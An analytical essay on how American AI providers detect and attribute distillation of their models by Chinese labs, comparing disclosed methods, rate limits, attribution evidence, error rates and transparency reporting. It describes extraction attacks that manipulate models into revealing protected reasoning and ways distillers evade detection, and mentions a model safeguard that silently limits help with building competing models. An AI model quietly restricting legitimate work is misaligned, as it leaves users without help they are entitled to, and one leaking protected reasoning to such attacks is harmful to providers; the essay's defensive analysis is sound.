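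Model rankings don't show whether distillation took place either. In Alibaba's own benchmarks in August, a preview of Qwen3.8 ranked behind Fable 5 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Distilling Fable might produce that result, but a very good lab might also reach it independently.

A sudden loss of access would be more informative, because if distillation is the core of these labs' work, their progress should slow noticeably once they can no longer collect reasoning traces from American models. If Anthropic has cut off most of that supply, as it reported in October, the labs' models in 2027 could offer a partial test. The test will be a poor one if the labs have switched to collecting traces from Gemini.

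## How the disclosed methods compare

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all hide most of their models' reasoning from customers and watch for attempts to extract it. None has published enough for an outsider to reproduce its findings. They differ more in what they count, whom they name and which customers they accept.

OpenAI gave no traffic count for DeepSeek but published more about a later campaign, which *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) traces back to the first week of July. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing reasoning that the company protects, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, put the scale at 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to Moonshot, but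 Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals named | Extraction of reasoning, scoring of answers, bulk synthetic data, disguised routers | Extraction of reasoning, wide range of tasks and languages | Extraction of reasoning, repetition, high volume in a few areas, shared payment methods, coordinated timing |
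| Unit of scale | None for DeepSeek; extraction requests and accounts for the July campaign | Prompts | Exchanges, usually with accounts |
| Actor named | DeepSeek, Moonshot, users linked to Alibaba | Nobody | Seven Chinese labs |
| Grounds for attribution | Accounts associated with DeepSeek employees; people associated with Moonshot | None given | Network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure, reports from other companies |
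| Action taken | Removing users, protecting reasoning, telling the US government | Summarising reasoning, defences that degrade student models | Banning accounts and whole organisations, blocking requests, summarising reasoning, checking identities |
| Withheld | Scale of the DeepSeek activity, evidence behind the company links | Accounts, dates, actor, whether it closed the accounts | Logs, the metadata itself, how it separates distillers from others in shared accounts |

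The disclosed cases probably overrepresent attempts to extract reasoning, because these are easier to spot than grading or coding requests. A lab that collected only ordinary answers at a modest rate would be much harder to notice and might not appear in anyone's figures.

The providers count different things, which makes their figures hard to compare. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, more than 1,400 times OpenAI's 16,000 requests. But OpenAI counted only attempts at extraction, while Anthropic's total covers everything it attributed to Moonshot's distillation, apparently including ordinary questions from Kimi customers. Moonshot may well have used Claude more heavily than GPT, but the difference can't be calculated from these two figures.

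Naming a company gives outsiders something to check. Once Anthropic had named Alibaba and particular Qwen models, anyone could compare the dates of the traffic with the models' release dates, and other providers could search their own records. Nobody can do this with Google's February case because Google did not name a company, though it may have had a good reason, such as not knowing who was responsible.

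### Requests per account per day

The simplest defence against bulk collection is a daily limit on each account. Anthropic's September figures give a rough idea of which campaigns such a limit would have caught, if each campaign's requests are divided by its accounts and then by the days it ran.

| Traffic | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
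| Zhipu, cleaning reasoning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | Under 6 |

Zhipu's rate assumes that Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges cover the same ten days, which the report implies but doesn't quite say.

A limit of 500 requests a day would have stopped Alibaba's average account well before the day was over, but would have missed the other three. Lowering it to 200 would also catch Zhipu, along with plenty of programmers, because four agentic tasks of 50 requests each reach 200. To catch Moonshot, Anthropic would have to cut customers off after about five requests, which would make Claude useless for most work.

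Alibaba could also have adapted by using more accounts. At 500 requests per account, it would have needed 6,000 accounts on its busiest day instead of 3,500, and Anthropic had already counted almost 25,000 over the spring.

Limits work much better on groups of accounts than on single accounts. Xiaomi's accounts together sent about 20,000 requests a day, and Moonshot's sent about 30,000. That much traffic from one unknown customer is worth investigating, even if each account looks ordinary. Anthropic therefore has to work out which accounts belong together before it can use their volume to detect distillation.

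Linking accounts to a single operator is hard because the links often form chains. Account A may share a payment card with account B, which shares a network address with account C. If the address belongs to a university or a large office, that match could link a distiller's accounts to those of hundreds of unrelated users. A provider can reduce the risk by requiring several independent matches, but it will then miss operators who vary their cards, addresses and software. Anthropic said in February that Moonshot had used several types of account and routes of access, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

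The rates are averages calculated from rounded figures, as if every account had been active for the whole period. If each account had lasted only a day, Xiaomi's would have sent about 270 requests each and Moonshot's about 56. The traffic may also have been uneven. If a tenth of Xiaomi's accounts had sent nine tenths of its requests over the full 20 days, those accounts would have averaged 120 a day. All of these rates are below 500 a day, but a limit of 200 would catch Xiaomi's accounts if they lasted only a day.

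The July campaign against OpenAI averaged only four extraction requests per account. A volume limit would not have caught it, but software that examines content might have, because the requests themselves were suspicious. The requests Moonshot forwarded were harder to identify by content because many were normal questions from real customers.

### What the attribution evidence supports

Evidence about accounts can support four claims of increasing strength: that the accounts are coordinated, that one operator controls them, that a company's staff are behind them, and that the company used the outputs to train a released model. The disclosures often move quickly from one claim to the next.

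Coordination is the easiest to establish. Anthropic saw DeepSeek's accounts send identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. But unconnected accounts can also look coordinated, because thousands of programmers may use the same coding tool, which puts the same instructions in front of every request, and scheduled jobs often start on the hour. The evidence is stronger when accounts change their behaviour together for no publicly known reason.

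Shared payment cards or servers, or a rapid move to a second pool of accounts after a ban, are better evidence that one operator controls the accounts, though that operator may be only a reseller.

To connect the traffic to a company, a provider needs evidence that points to that company's staff or internal systems. Anthropic said it had traced accounts to DeepSeek researchers and matched metadata to senior people at Moonshot. OpenAI said the accounts it saw were associated with DeepSeek employees. This step is the most important one for a public accusation, but neither company has shown outsiders its evidence. A link to staff also does not show whether their managers approved or what the staff did with the answers.

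The claim that the outputs helped to train a released model needs evidence from inside the lab, such as training code, a dataset or a witness. Anthropic makes this claim about Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The US agencies make nearly as strong a claim about several labs. According to Caixin Global (2026), they accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 and GPT-4o data for Kimi K2, in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The accusation is unusually specific but, like Anthropic, the agencies published no training records.

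OpenAI's experience with K3 shows how hard it can be to link suspicious traffic to a trained model. In July Brockman would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled K3 from OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. The campaign OpenAI later linked to Moonshot had begun that month, but OpenAI may not yet have known about it, or whether any of the material went into K3.

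Uncertainty also grows with each inference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider is 95% sure that one operator controls a group of accounts. If that is right, it is 90% sure that the operator works for a particular lab, and if that is also right, 80% sure that the lab trained a released model on the answers. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%. "High confidence" in naming a lab therefore doesn't justify the same confidence in a claim about its models.

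A provider can sometimes skip the earlier steps. Anthropic says SenseTime bought other people's exchanges with Claude and trained on them, so it didn't need coordinated accounts of its own. Good evidence of the purchase and the training would make a strong case even if the traffic had looked normal.

### Different customers, different violations

The providers also disagree about who may use their models. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying advanced AI to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both providers confirmed this, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). The three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

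The sales are legal. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains that American export controls apply to particular organisations and places, and Singapore isn't restricted. According to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), existing rules blocked direct access to a few of the most advanced models, including GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. But there was no general ban on selling AI software to companies headquartered in China.

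InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026) gives the fullest account of the companies' replies. OpenAI said it doesn't offer its models directly in China, but accepts companies with Chinese owners or managers in places where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation. It doesn't treat a company's nationality as the only factor. Google said its services were available in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation. Anthropic bars Chinese companies and their subsidiaries everywhere.

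An engineer at Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary who wants help with payment software can be an ordinary customer of OpenAI or Google, but would break Anthropic's rules with the first request to Claude. All three providers forbid saving the answers to train Qwen.

Anthropic therefore has less to prove before it bans an account. A reliable link to a Chinese company is enough, whatever the requests are for. OpenAI and Google also have to judge what an accepted customer is doing with the answers, which is much harder to establish. OpenAI made that judgement in June when it cut off API users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation. It reported the case to the US government.

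The same month, Anthropic accused Alibaba in its letter to the two senators. The two findings may not be independent, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cooperate against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum.

The access rules also affect how suspicious a false identity is. A Chinese company can't buy Claude openly anywhere, so it may use a false name on an Anthropic account only because it wants a good coding assistant. Using fake accounts to access GPT is more suspicious if the company could buy it through its Singapore office, though its engineers in mainland China may simply want access from their desks.

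For the same reason, bans aren't directly comparable. Anthropic can ban an account for its owner's nationality, its location, distillation, or all of these at once. If Anthropic closed more Chinese accounts than OpenAI, that wouldn't necessarily mean more people were distilling Claude.

I think there is a reasonable case for either policy. OpenAI and Google get customers with real names and billing records, who have something to lose if they break the terms. But such a customer can mix distillation with a lot of legitimate business traffic. Anthropic avoids this problem by refusing the customer, but then has to deal with the same company's staff coming in through resellers. It conceded to the Financial Times that its rule is difficult to enforce and had just begun closing off ways around it. Google also conceded that location restrictions are easy to get around.

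### What each action costs

Banning an account does little to hinder a distiller who has another ready. Just Security says that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. But bans can work well with volume limits, because a distiller who spreads requests thinly across accounts needs each one to last.

Fast detection matters most against accounts that send few requests, which are also the hardest to detect. If a new account costs $5 and the provider bans it after one day, it adds about 0.6 cents to the cost of each request at Alibaba's peak rate of 860 requests a day. At Moonshot's rate of under six, it adds about 90 cents, which would make bulk collection very expensive. If the slower account lasts 30 days, the extra cost falls to about 3 cents. The $5 is only an example, and a reseller can share the cost among many customers.

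If a provider closes an honest customer's account by mistake, the customer may lose access to work in progress or to a product that depends on the model. The harm is serious but usually limited to one person or business.

Organisation-wide bans also take away reserve accounts, such as Alibaba's second pool, so the operators have to start again. But a mistake does much more harm, because wrongly linking accounts could shut out a whole company. In a shared proxy network, the ban also affects people who never distilled anything. Many of them are breaking Anthropic's regional rules, but some may not know that their app uses a reseller.

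Blocking a single request is gentler on honest customers, who lose one answer and can try again or complain. But a distiller can also try again, and learns something from each refusal. The lab that sent Claude over 12,000 trial requests then used the few approaches that worked in a larger campaign. Blocking therefore works best if the provider also investigates the accounts behind failed attempts.

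Summarising the reasoning reduces the value of every stolen answer, including those from accounts the provider never finds. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. The Claude Opus 4.8 comparison that Wallstreetcn reported in October had a similar result, so the benefit to providers seems real.

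OpenAI has also made the full reasoning harder to reach. Its software checks for reasoning that leaks into instructions to outside tools, and its API drops stored reasoning when someone edits an earlier message. In OpenAI's internal test, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

O'Shei, a developer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents. The written reasoning is not completely reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. If the customer can't see it, the agent may delete files or change a database before anyone notices. Every customer bears this risk, not just those a provider wrongly suspects. A good summary might preserve most of the warning signs, but the customer has to trust the provider to include them.

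Altering answers only for suspected distillers, as the US agencies recommend, leaves most customers unaffected. It can also waste a distiller's money, because the distiller may not notice the damage until after training. But a wrongly suspected customer may never find out that their answers were altered, so I would want a provider to be very sure before doing this. A visible block seems fairer in doubtful cases.

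Identity checks add more to the price of a replacement account than email or phone checks do, even if resellers recruit people to pass them. Most honest customers would find an identity check a nuisance, but it can be a serious obstacle for someone who lacks the right documents or has good reasons not to give them to an AI company. A researcher travelling through an unsupported country could face the same check as a reseller. Checking only accounts with other warning signs, as Anthropic does, seems better than checking everyone.

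Legal action could cost a large company far more than any ban. A court could award damages or order a lab to hand over its training records, which might show whether it trained on a provider's outputs. Traffic logs can't show this. Legal action would also do little harm to honest customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned of possible legal action in February 2026, but none of the three providers appears to have sued anyone over distillation by early December.

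A Singapore subsidiary that signed a contract with OpenAI or Google should be easier to sue than an anonymous customer of a reseller. But the provider would be suing a paying client, would still have to show that the subsidiary broke the terms, and might have to reveal in court how its detectors work. It might therefore prefer to close the account quietly and tell the government, as OpenAI did with the users linked to Alibaba.

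The government can impose penalties that a provider can't. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and might impose sanctions within weeks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called those models "excellent" and urged the government to let American companies use them. Sanctions on a model could therefore hurt businesses that use it but have never had an account with the lab that made it.

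## What outsiders can judge about effectiveness

To judge whether a provider's defences work, an outsider needs to know how much distillation the provider misses and how many honest customers it mistakenly targets. Instead, the disclosures mostly report how much distillation the provider found.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged traffic that comes from unauthorised distillation. Recall is the share of all unauthorised distillation that the provider flags.

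precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

True positives (TP) are distillation traffic the provider flags, false positives (FP) are legitimate traffic it flags, and false negatives (FN) are distillation traffic it misses.

Suppose a provider reports that distillers sent it 10 million exchanges. With invented numbers, two very different situations could lie behind that report:

| | High recall | Low recall |
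|---|---|---|
| Exchanges reported | 10 million | 10 million |
| Real distillation among them | 9 million | 9 million |
| Distillation missed | 1 million | 81 million |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 90% | 10% |

An outsider sees only the top row. The provider can estimate its precision by checking a sample of the exchanges it flagged, but it can't count the ones it missed, so it may not know its recall either. None of the three companies has published a recall figure.

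### From 16 million to 190 million exchanges

In February, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges. The five campaigns with a count in its September report add up to about 190 million, almost twelve times as many. It is tempting to conclude that distillation of Claude grew twelvefold, but a reported count depends on three things:

reported count = actual distillation × recall ÷ precision

The same rise could have occurred if distillation stayed constant and recall went from 5% to 60%, or if distillation tripled and recall quadrupled. The count would also have risen, and precision fallen, if Anthropic attributed more of the traffic in shared accounts to the labs and some of that traffic came from other people.

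Each explanation has some evidence behind it. Only DeepSeek and Moonshot are counted in both disclosures, and their combined total rose about tenfold, from roughly 3.6 million to 35 million. Adding new labs to the list can't explain that part of the rise. But Anthropic strengthened its classifiers when it launched Fable 5 in June, shortly before the two weeks in July that it chose for DeepSeek's count. Moonshot's September total also seems to include requests it forwarded for its customers, a practice Anthropic hadn't described in February.

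Alibaba accounts for four fifths of the 190 million but did not appear in Anthropic's February disclosure. If the NSA, CISA and FBI are right that Alibaba and StepFun were distilling Claude by early 2026, that disclosure left out at least two labs, and Anthropic's September report still left out StepFun. Anthropic may have seen the traffic without being sure who sent it. Either way, the February count was probably well short of the total, so part of the later rise is likely to reflect better detection or attribution by Anthropic.

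### The fall in October

A falling count is just as ambiguous. Anthropic based its October result, a fall of around 90 to 99 percent, on "early evidence".

That range is wide. If a lab had been extracting 100 billion reasoning tokens, a 90% cut would leave it with 10 billion, half the size of the fine-tuning set that Lambert cited for Olmo 3. A 99% cut would leave it with 1 billion.

Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers took 100 units of data and Anthropic detected 80. The distillers then switch to a method that is harder to detect and take 50 units, of which Anthropic detects 4. Anthropic would measure a fall of 95%, although the true fall was 50%.

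Much of the fall was probably real. Some of Anthropic's changes block known extraction methods directly, whether or not anyone notices the attempt. The reported move of Chinese developers to Gemini also makes more sense if Claude had become harder to distil. But the result covers only reasoning tokens, while the February and September counts cover whole exchanges, so the three figures are not directly comparable.

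### Speed, displacement and cost

The time a provider takes to detect a campaign matters because the distiller keeps collecting answers until then. Wallstreetcn reported that Anthropic banned some accounts within two hours, but these could be the fastest cases. Even in two hours, the accounts in Alibaba's campaign would have collected about 250,000 exchanges at their peak rate, more than the total Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in its February disclosure.

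On 30 September OpenAI wrote that it had "recently identified and disrupted" a campaign it linked to Moonshot, and that the earliest activity it had observed was in the first week of July. OpenAI could therefore have taken anywhere from a few days to nearly three months to detect and stop the campaign. Google's only statement on timing is that it recognised its February case "in real time".

The disclosures give neither a median time nor the number of exchanges that a typical account obtained before its ban. A median would be much more informative than the best case or a start date, especially together with the time taken for the slowest tenth of campaigns. The number of exchanges would be more informative still, because a slow account that lasts a month may collect less than a fast one that lasts an hour.

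Anthropic has reported displacement within its own service, when Alibaba moved to another pool of accounts. Displacement between providers is harder to measure, because each company can see only its own side of the move. According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic warned in October that distillers would switch to less protected models unless other developers and platforms also built defences. If that happens, Anthropic's defences will protect its own business but do little to slow the Chinese labs, which is what American officials care about.

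Cost is probably the best single measure of success, since a defence that can't stop distillation may still make it too expensive. Suppose a lab spends $100 on accounts and requests and gets 1,000 usable reasoning traces, at 10 cents each. If new safeguards block 95% of its attempts and it still pays for the blocked ones, it gets 50 traces for the same money, at $2 each. A rich lab might still pay twenty times as much for difficult problems, because a worked solution from a human expert can cost far more. Anthropic has described several measures that raise this cost, such as charging for blocked requests, but hasn't estimated by how much.

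Anthropic's reported results don't include the student model's score before training, so outsiders can't use them to work out how much the student gained and judge whether $2 is a high or low price for that gain.

### Honest customers among the banned

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. They cover every kind of violation, from fraud to requests for help with weapons.

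| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The earliest row comes from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals.

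In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and overturned almost 25 times as many bans. The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have become less accurate as it banned more accounts. It may also have reviewed appeals more carefully or banned a different mix of customers. Some of the appeals were probably against bans from the previous six months.

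The 42,000 overturned bans amount to about 0.4% of the total, but that is closer to a minimum error rate than an estimate, because someone who loses a free account may open another or use ChatGPT instead of appealing. If a third of wrongly banned customers appealed and half of them succeeded, there would have been about 250,000 mistakes, or roughly 2% of bans. But Anthropic may sometimes restore an account out of leniency, even though the original ban wasn't a mistake.

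The published totals for bans and appeals show little about distillation, because distillation bans are too few to affect them. Wallstreetcn put the number of these bans in the tens of thousands. Suppose Anthropic banned 50,000 accounts for distillation and half of those bans were wrong. If the wrongly banned customers appealed at the usual rate, they would file fewer than 900 appeals. That is too few to notice among 398,000, so the totals couldn't reveal even a 50% error rate.

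Anthropic's listed reasons for a ban include repeated violations of its usage policy, creating an account in an unsupported place and breaching its terms. A distiller could do all three, and a banned customer may not learn which reason applied. In one public complaint, a customer who had been travelling, and may have used a VPN to hide their location, could only guess at the cause, but may well have looked like a proxy service. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts, uses Anthropic's totals for late 2025 to show the scale of the problem and argues that every appeal should get a proper review and a specific explanation. These complaints are worth taking seriously, but they don't show how often bans are wrong, because some come from people who were rightly banned and many wrongly banned people never complain.

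OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives government requests for data and more than 126,000 child safety reports for the first half of 2026, but no totals for bans or appeals.

Anthropic's reported false positive rate for its extraction classifier, the share of honest requests it flags, is more directly relevant. The rate is below 0.1%, but that doesn't guarantee high precision, the share of flagged requests that are real attempts to extract reasoning. Suppose customers send a billion requests, 2 million of which are attempts, and the classifier catches 90% of those. It flags 1.8 million attempts and up to about a million honest requests, so precision could be as low as 64%. If there were 20 million attempts instead, the same classifier's precision would be at least about 95%. Outsiders don't know how common the attempts are, so they can't calculate precision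 from the published rate. They also don't know how many flagged requests trigger a ban.

Anthropic could easily publish the share of customers affected, as it has done for a different safeguard in Fable 5. That safeguard limits the model's help with developing competing models and doesn't tell the user when it does so. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from AI researchers against the safeguard, which Anthropic had described deep in a 319-page safety document. According to a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This estimate doesn't separate correct interventions from mistakes, but it does put an upper limit on how many customers could have a reason to complain.

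### Estimating how many labs nobody has named

Ecologists have a method for counting animals they haven't seen. They catch 100 fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. Later they catch 50 fish and find tags on 10. A fifth of the new catch has tags, so the 100 tagged fish are probably about a fifth of the lake's population, which makes 500 fish. This is called capture-recapture, and the formula is

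N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish in both.

The US advisory and Anthropic's September report can serve as the two samples in a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of labs. The advisory names six labs and Anthropic's report names seven. Five are on both lists: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu. The estimated total is 6 × 7 / 5, or about eight labs. The two lists together already name eight, since StepFun appears only in the advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime only in Anthropic's report. Taken literally, the estimate means that hardly any labs remain undetected.

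That estimate is much too reassuring. The formula works only if a lab on Anthropic's list is no more likely than any other to be on the government's. But Anthropic had shared findings with the government since at least February, and in the April memo quoted by Lawfare, the government promised to share information with the companies. If one side copies names from the other, the overlap grows, and the estimate shrinks because the overlap is in the denominator.

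Suppose the agencies learned of three of the five shared labs only from Anthropic. They would then have identified three labs independently, two of them also on Anthropic's list, and the estimate would be 3 × 7 / 2, or 10.5. If they had learned of four that way, it would be 2 × 7 / 1, or 14.

Conspicuous labs cause a similar problem even without copying. A company that sends millions of requests a day will probably appear on every list, while a careful one may appear on none. A lab that distilled only Gemini could not appear in Anthropic's logs. For all these reasons, the true number is probably higher than eight. A false accusation would make the estimate too high, but one mistake would make little difference. If StepFun were innocent, for example, the estimate would drop from about eight to seven.

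Both lists also cover only Chinese companies. In *The Distillation Panic*, Lambert quotes Elon Musk, who answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his AI company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's technology. Lambert thinks most startups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely done some distillation from Claude, GPT or Gemini too. So even a perfect estimate from these lists would cover only Chinese labs with large covert campaigns, which are a small part of everyone who breaks the terms.

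The method would work much better on accounts than on companies, because five shared names are far too few. If Anthropic had linked 4,000 payment cards to distillation, OpenAI had linked 3,000, and 600 were on both lists, the estimate would be 20,000 cards in total, and Anthropic would have found about 20% of them. Software can compare two such lists without revealing the entries that don't match. The companies would need to do this before they exchanged warnings, since otherwise they would be copying from each other again. Distillers who used separate cards for each provider would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

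### Checks that would tell outsiders more

The most direct way to measure recall is to plant test campaigns. A provider's management could hire an outside team to imitate distillers, without warning the staff who run the detectors, and count how many campaigns the staff caught. If they caught 30 out of 50, recall on that kind of campaign would be about 60%, with a margin of error of around 14 percentage points. The test would also measure how long detection took and how many exchanges the team obtained. The team could also imitate honest customers with suspicious habits, such as academics who run large benchmarks, and record how many lost their accounts.

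The test's result would depend on how well the testers imitated real distillers. An outside team can write convincing requests, but it would struggle to reproduce a reseller with thousands of real customers, and it shouldn't open accounts with stolen cards. The test would therefore probably overestimate recall against the most sophisticated operators, though it would still be much better than having no estimate.

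An auditor bound by confidentiality could check precision fairly easily by examining a random sample of banned accounts. Recall is harder to check, because the auditor must look for distillation in traffic that the provider did not flag. If one unflagged account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten distillers' accounts. The auditor could save effort by sampling more heavily from accounts that came close to being banned, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. Customers might reasonably object to another company reading their requests, so the auditor should start with metadata and read the text only when necessary.

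Even the auditor would have to infer what happened to the answers. Planted campaigns avoid that problem because the testers know which traffic is theirs.

Outsiders can also watch the resale market without the providers' help. If Anthropic's bans work, resold access to Claude should become more expensive relative to the official price, and customers should have more trouble with dead accounts and substituted models. Researchers could record advertised prices every week and see whether they jump after a wave of bans, using ChinaTalk's figure of 10% of the normal price as a rough starting point. Prices are a noisy signal, because a new supply of stolen access keys could lower them even as defences improved. They also reflect how easily anyone can get access, whether or not they want to train a model.

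Providers could adopt common reporting units with very little effort. They could all publish the number of exchanges, output tokens and accounts for the same calendar quarter, and count attempts separately from answers that the distiller received. When better detection turns up old traffic, they should revise the earlier quarter's figures and explain why, as statistical offices do with economic growth. Readers could then see how much of a rise came from new distillation and how much from finding older cases. Counting in the same way would also make the information sharing that the US agencies recommend much easier.

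### What social media companies report

Social media companies have dealt with a similar problem for years. The number of posts they delete can rise because there is more abuse or because moderators find more of it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, therefore also estimates prevalence, the share of all content views that involve rule-breaking material. It does this by checking a random sample of views. The sample includes posts that moderators missed, so prevalence can show whether the problem itself is shrinking.

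An AI provider could estimate the share of its output tokens that goes to distillers in much the same way. This would be harder than identifying violent pictures, which reviewers can usually recognise on sight, because a single exchange rarely shows whether anybody will train on it. The provider would have to sample whole accounts and investigate their links to other accounts. The estimate would have a wide margin of error, but it would include some of the distillation that the classifiers missed.

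The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report regularly on content moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists government orders, user notices, complaints and the use of automated tools among the required topics. The law also requires indicators of the automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. OpenAI already reports median times in hours under this law, so reporting a median time to detect distillation would not be unusual.

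The reports required by the EU Digital Services Act currently give outsiders little information about distillation. OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the first version of the Sora video generator. It doesn't cover the company's API, an obvious route for bulk collection. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, and Anthropic noted that the official templates don't always suit that kind of service. If Anthropic wrongly cut off a German software company's API account, the mistake would probably not appear in its report. Legislators who wanted figures on distillation could extend these reporting duties to API access.

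Compulsory reporting doesn't guarantee useful data. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) evaluates the quality of data from the eight largest platforms in the EU after the rules standardised their reports. As the title suggests, some problems remained despite the common template.

An outside appeals body can provide a different kind of check. Courthouse News reported that Appeals Centre Europe, created under the same law, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026 and frequently overturned the platforms' decisions. Most moderation decisions may still be right, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The centre's reviewers don't work for the platforms whose decisions they review, whereas Anthropic's own Safeguards team decides the appeals in its published totals.

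### What secrecy protects

The providers have a good argument for keeping some details secret, because distillers study the defences closely. The lab that sent Claude over 12,000 trial requests was looking for gaps, and Anthropic says that labs developed new extraction techniques as its own protections improved. Publishing the exact signals and thresholds would save distillers that work. If Anthropic announced that it investigated any group of accounts above a certain size, distillers would keep their groups just below that size.

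Error rates and detection times are much less useful to a distiller than details of how detection works. If a lab learned that Anthropic catches 70% of distillation attempts, it still wouldn't know what gave the other labs away. Anthropic has already published more sensitive information, including the date after which new API accounts can't edit the context of Claude's reasoning. According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic described its methods partly to convince the rest of the industry that effective defence is possible.

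The accused labs may also know more than the public does. DeepSeek presumably knows roughly how many requests it sent to Claude in July. If it sent 24 million in the two weeks that Anthropic examined, it can infer from Anthropic's count of 12.1 million that about half went unnoticed or unattributed. Any lab named in a published count can estimate recall on its own traffic in this way. Keeping the overall recall figure secret therefore protects less than it seems to, and mostly withholds information from customers, researchers and legislators.

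Some statistics could still help distillers. Separate recall figures for each cloud platform would show them which route was safest, and a very low overall figure might encourage labs that had been afraid to try. Providers could avoid most of this risk by publishing only overall figures, rounding them and waiting six months. But a company with low recall could also withhold the figure to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell whether it did so for that reason or for security.

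### What the providers stand to gain

The providers have conflicting interests. A high count of distillation helps a company that wants chip controls, sanctions or permission to share information with competitors. Others can also use it to support much broader arguments. In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that every generation of American models that Chinese developers distil lets them lock in their gains just as AI may begin to speed up its own development. It used MiniMax as an example because Anthropic had accused the company of distillation and MiniMax claimed that its M2.7 model had helped with its own training. Anthropic's traffic counts can't show whether distillation contributed to that ability.

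Reporting a large fall in distillation can help a company reassure investors and customers. Anthropic published its October result while preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI also has an interest in defending its prices. At the July briefing where Brockman called distillation a technical question, he rejected the idea that Chinese models would undercut OpenAI and said that open models are not "magically cheap", according to Semafor.

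A company also has incentives not to find distillation at all. It loses revenue when it bans paying distillers, and it may prefer not to admit how much of its best work has leaked.

These interests are a reason to be careful, but they don't show that the figures are false. They matter most in choices left to the provider, such as which period to count, which unit to use and whether to publish at all. Anthropic used exchanges to report a threat and reasoning tokens to report progress. Both choices may have been sensible, but a company that committed to its measures in advance would have less room to pick flattering ones.

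Admissions that hurt the provider deserve more trust. Anthropic had little to gain from revealing that Alibaba quickly moved to other accounts after a ban, or that some of the 12,000 trial requests succeeded. OpenAI likewise published a test in which extraction worked more than half the time against GPT-6 Astra, although it was announcing a newer model that did far better.
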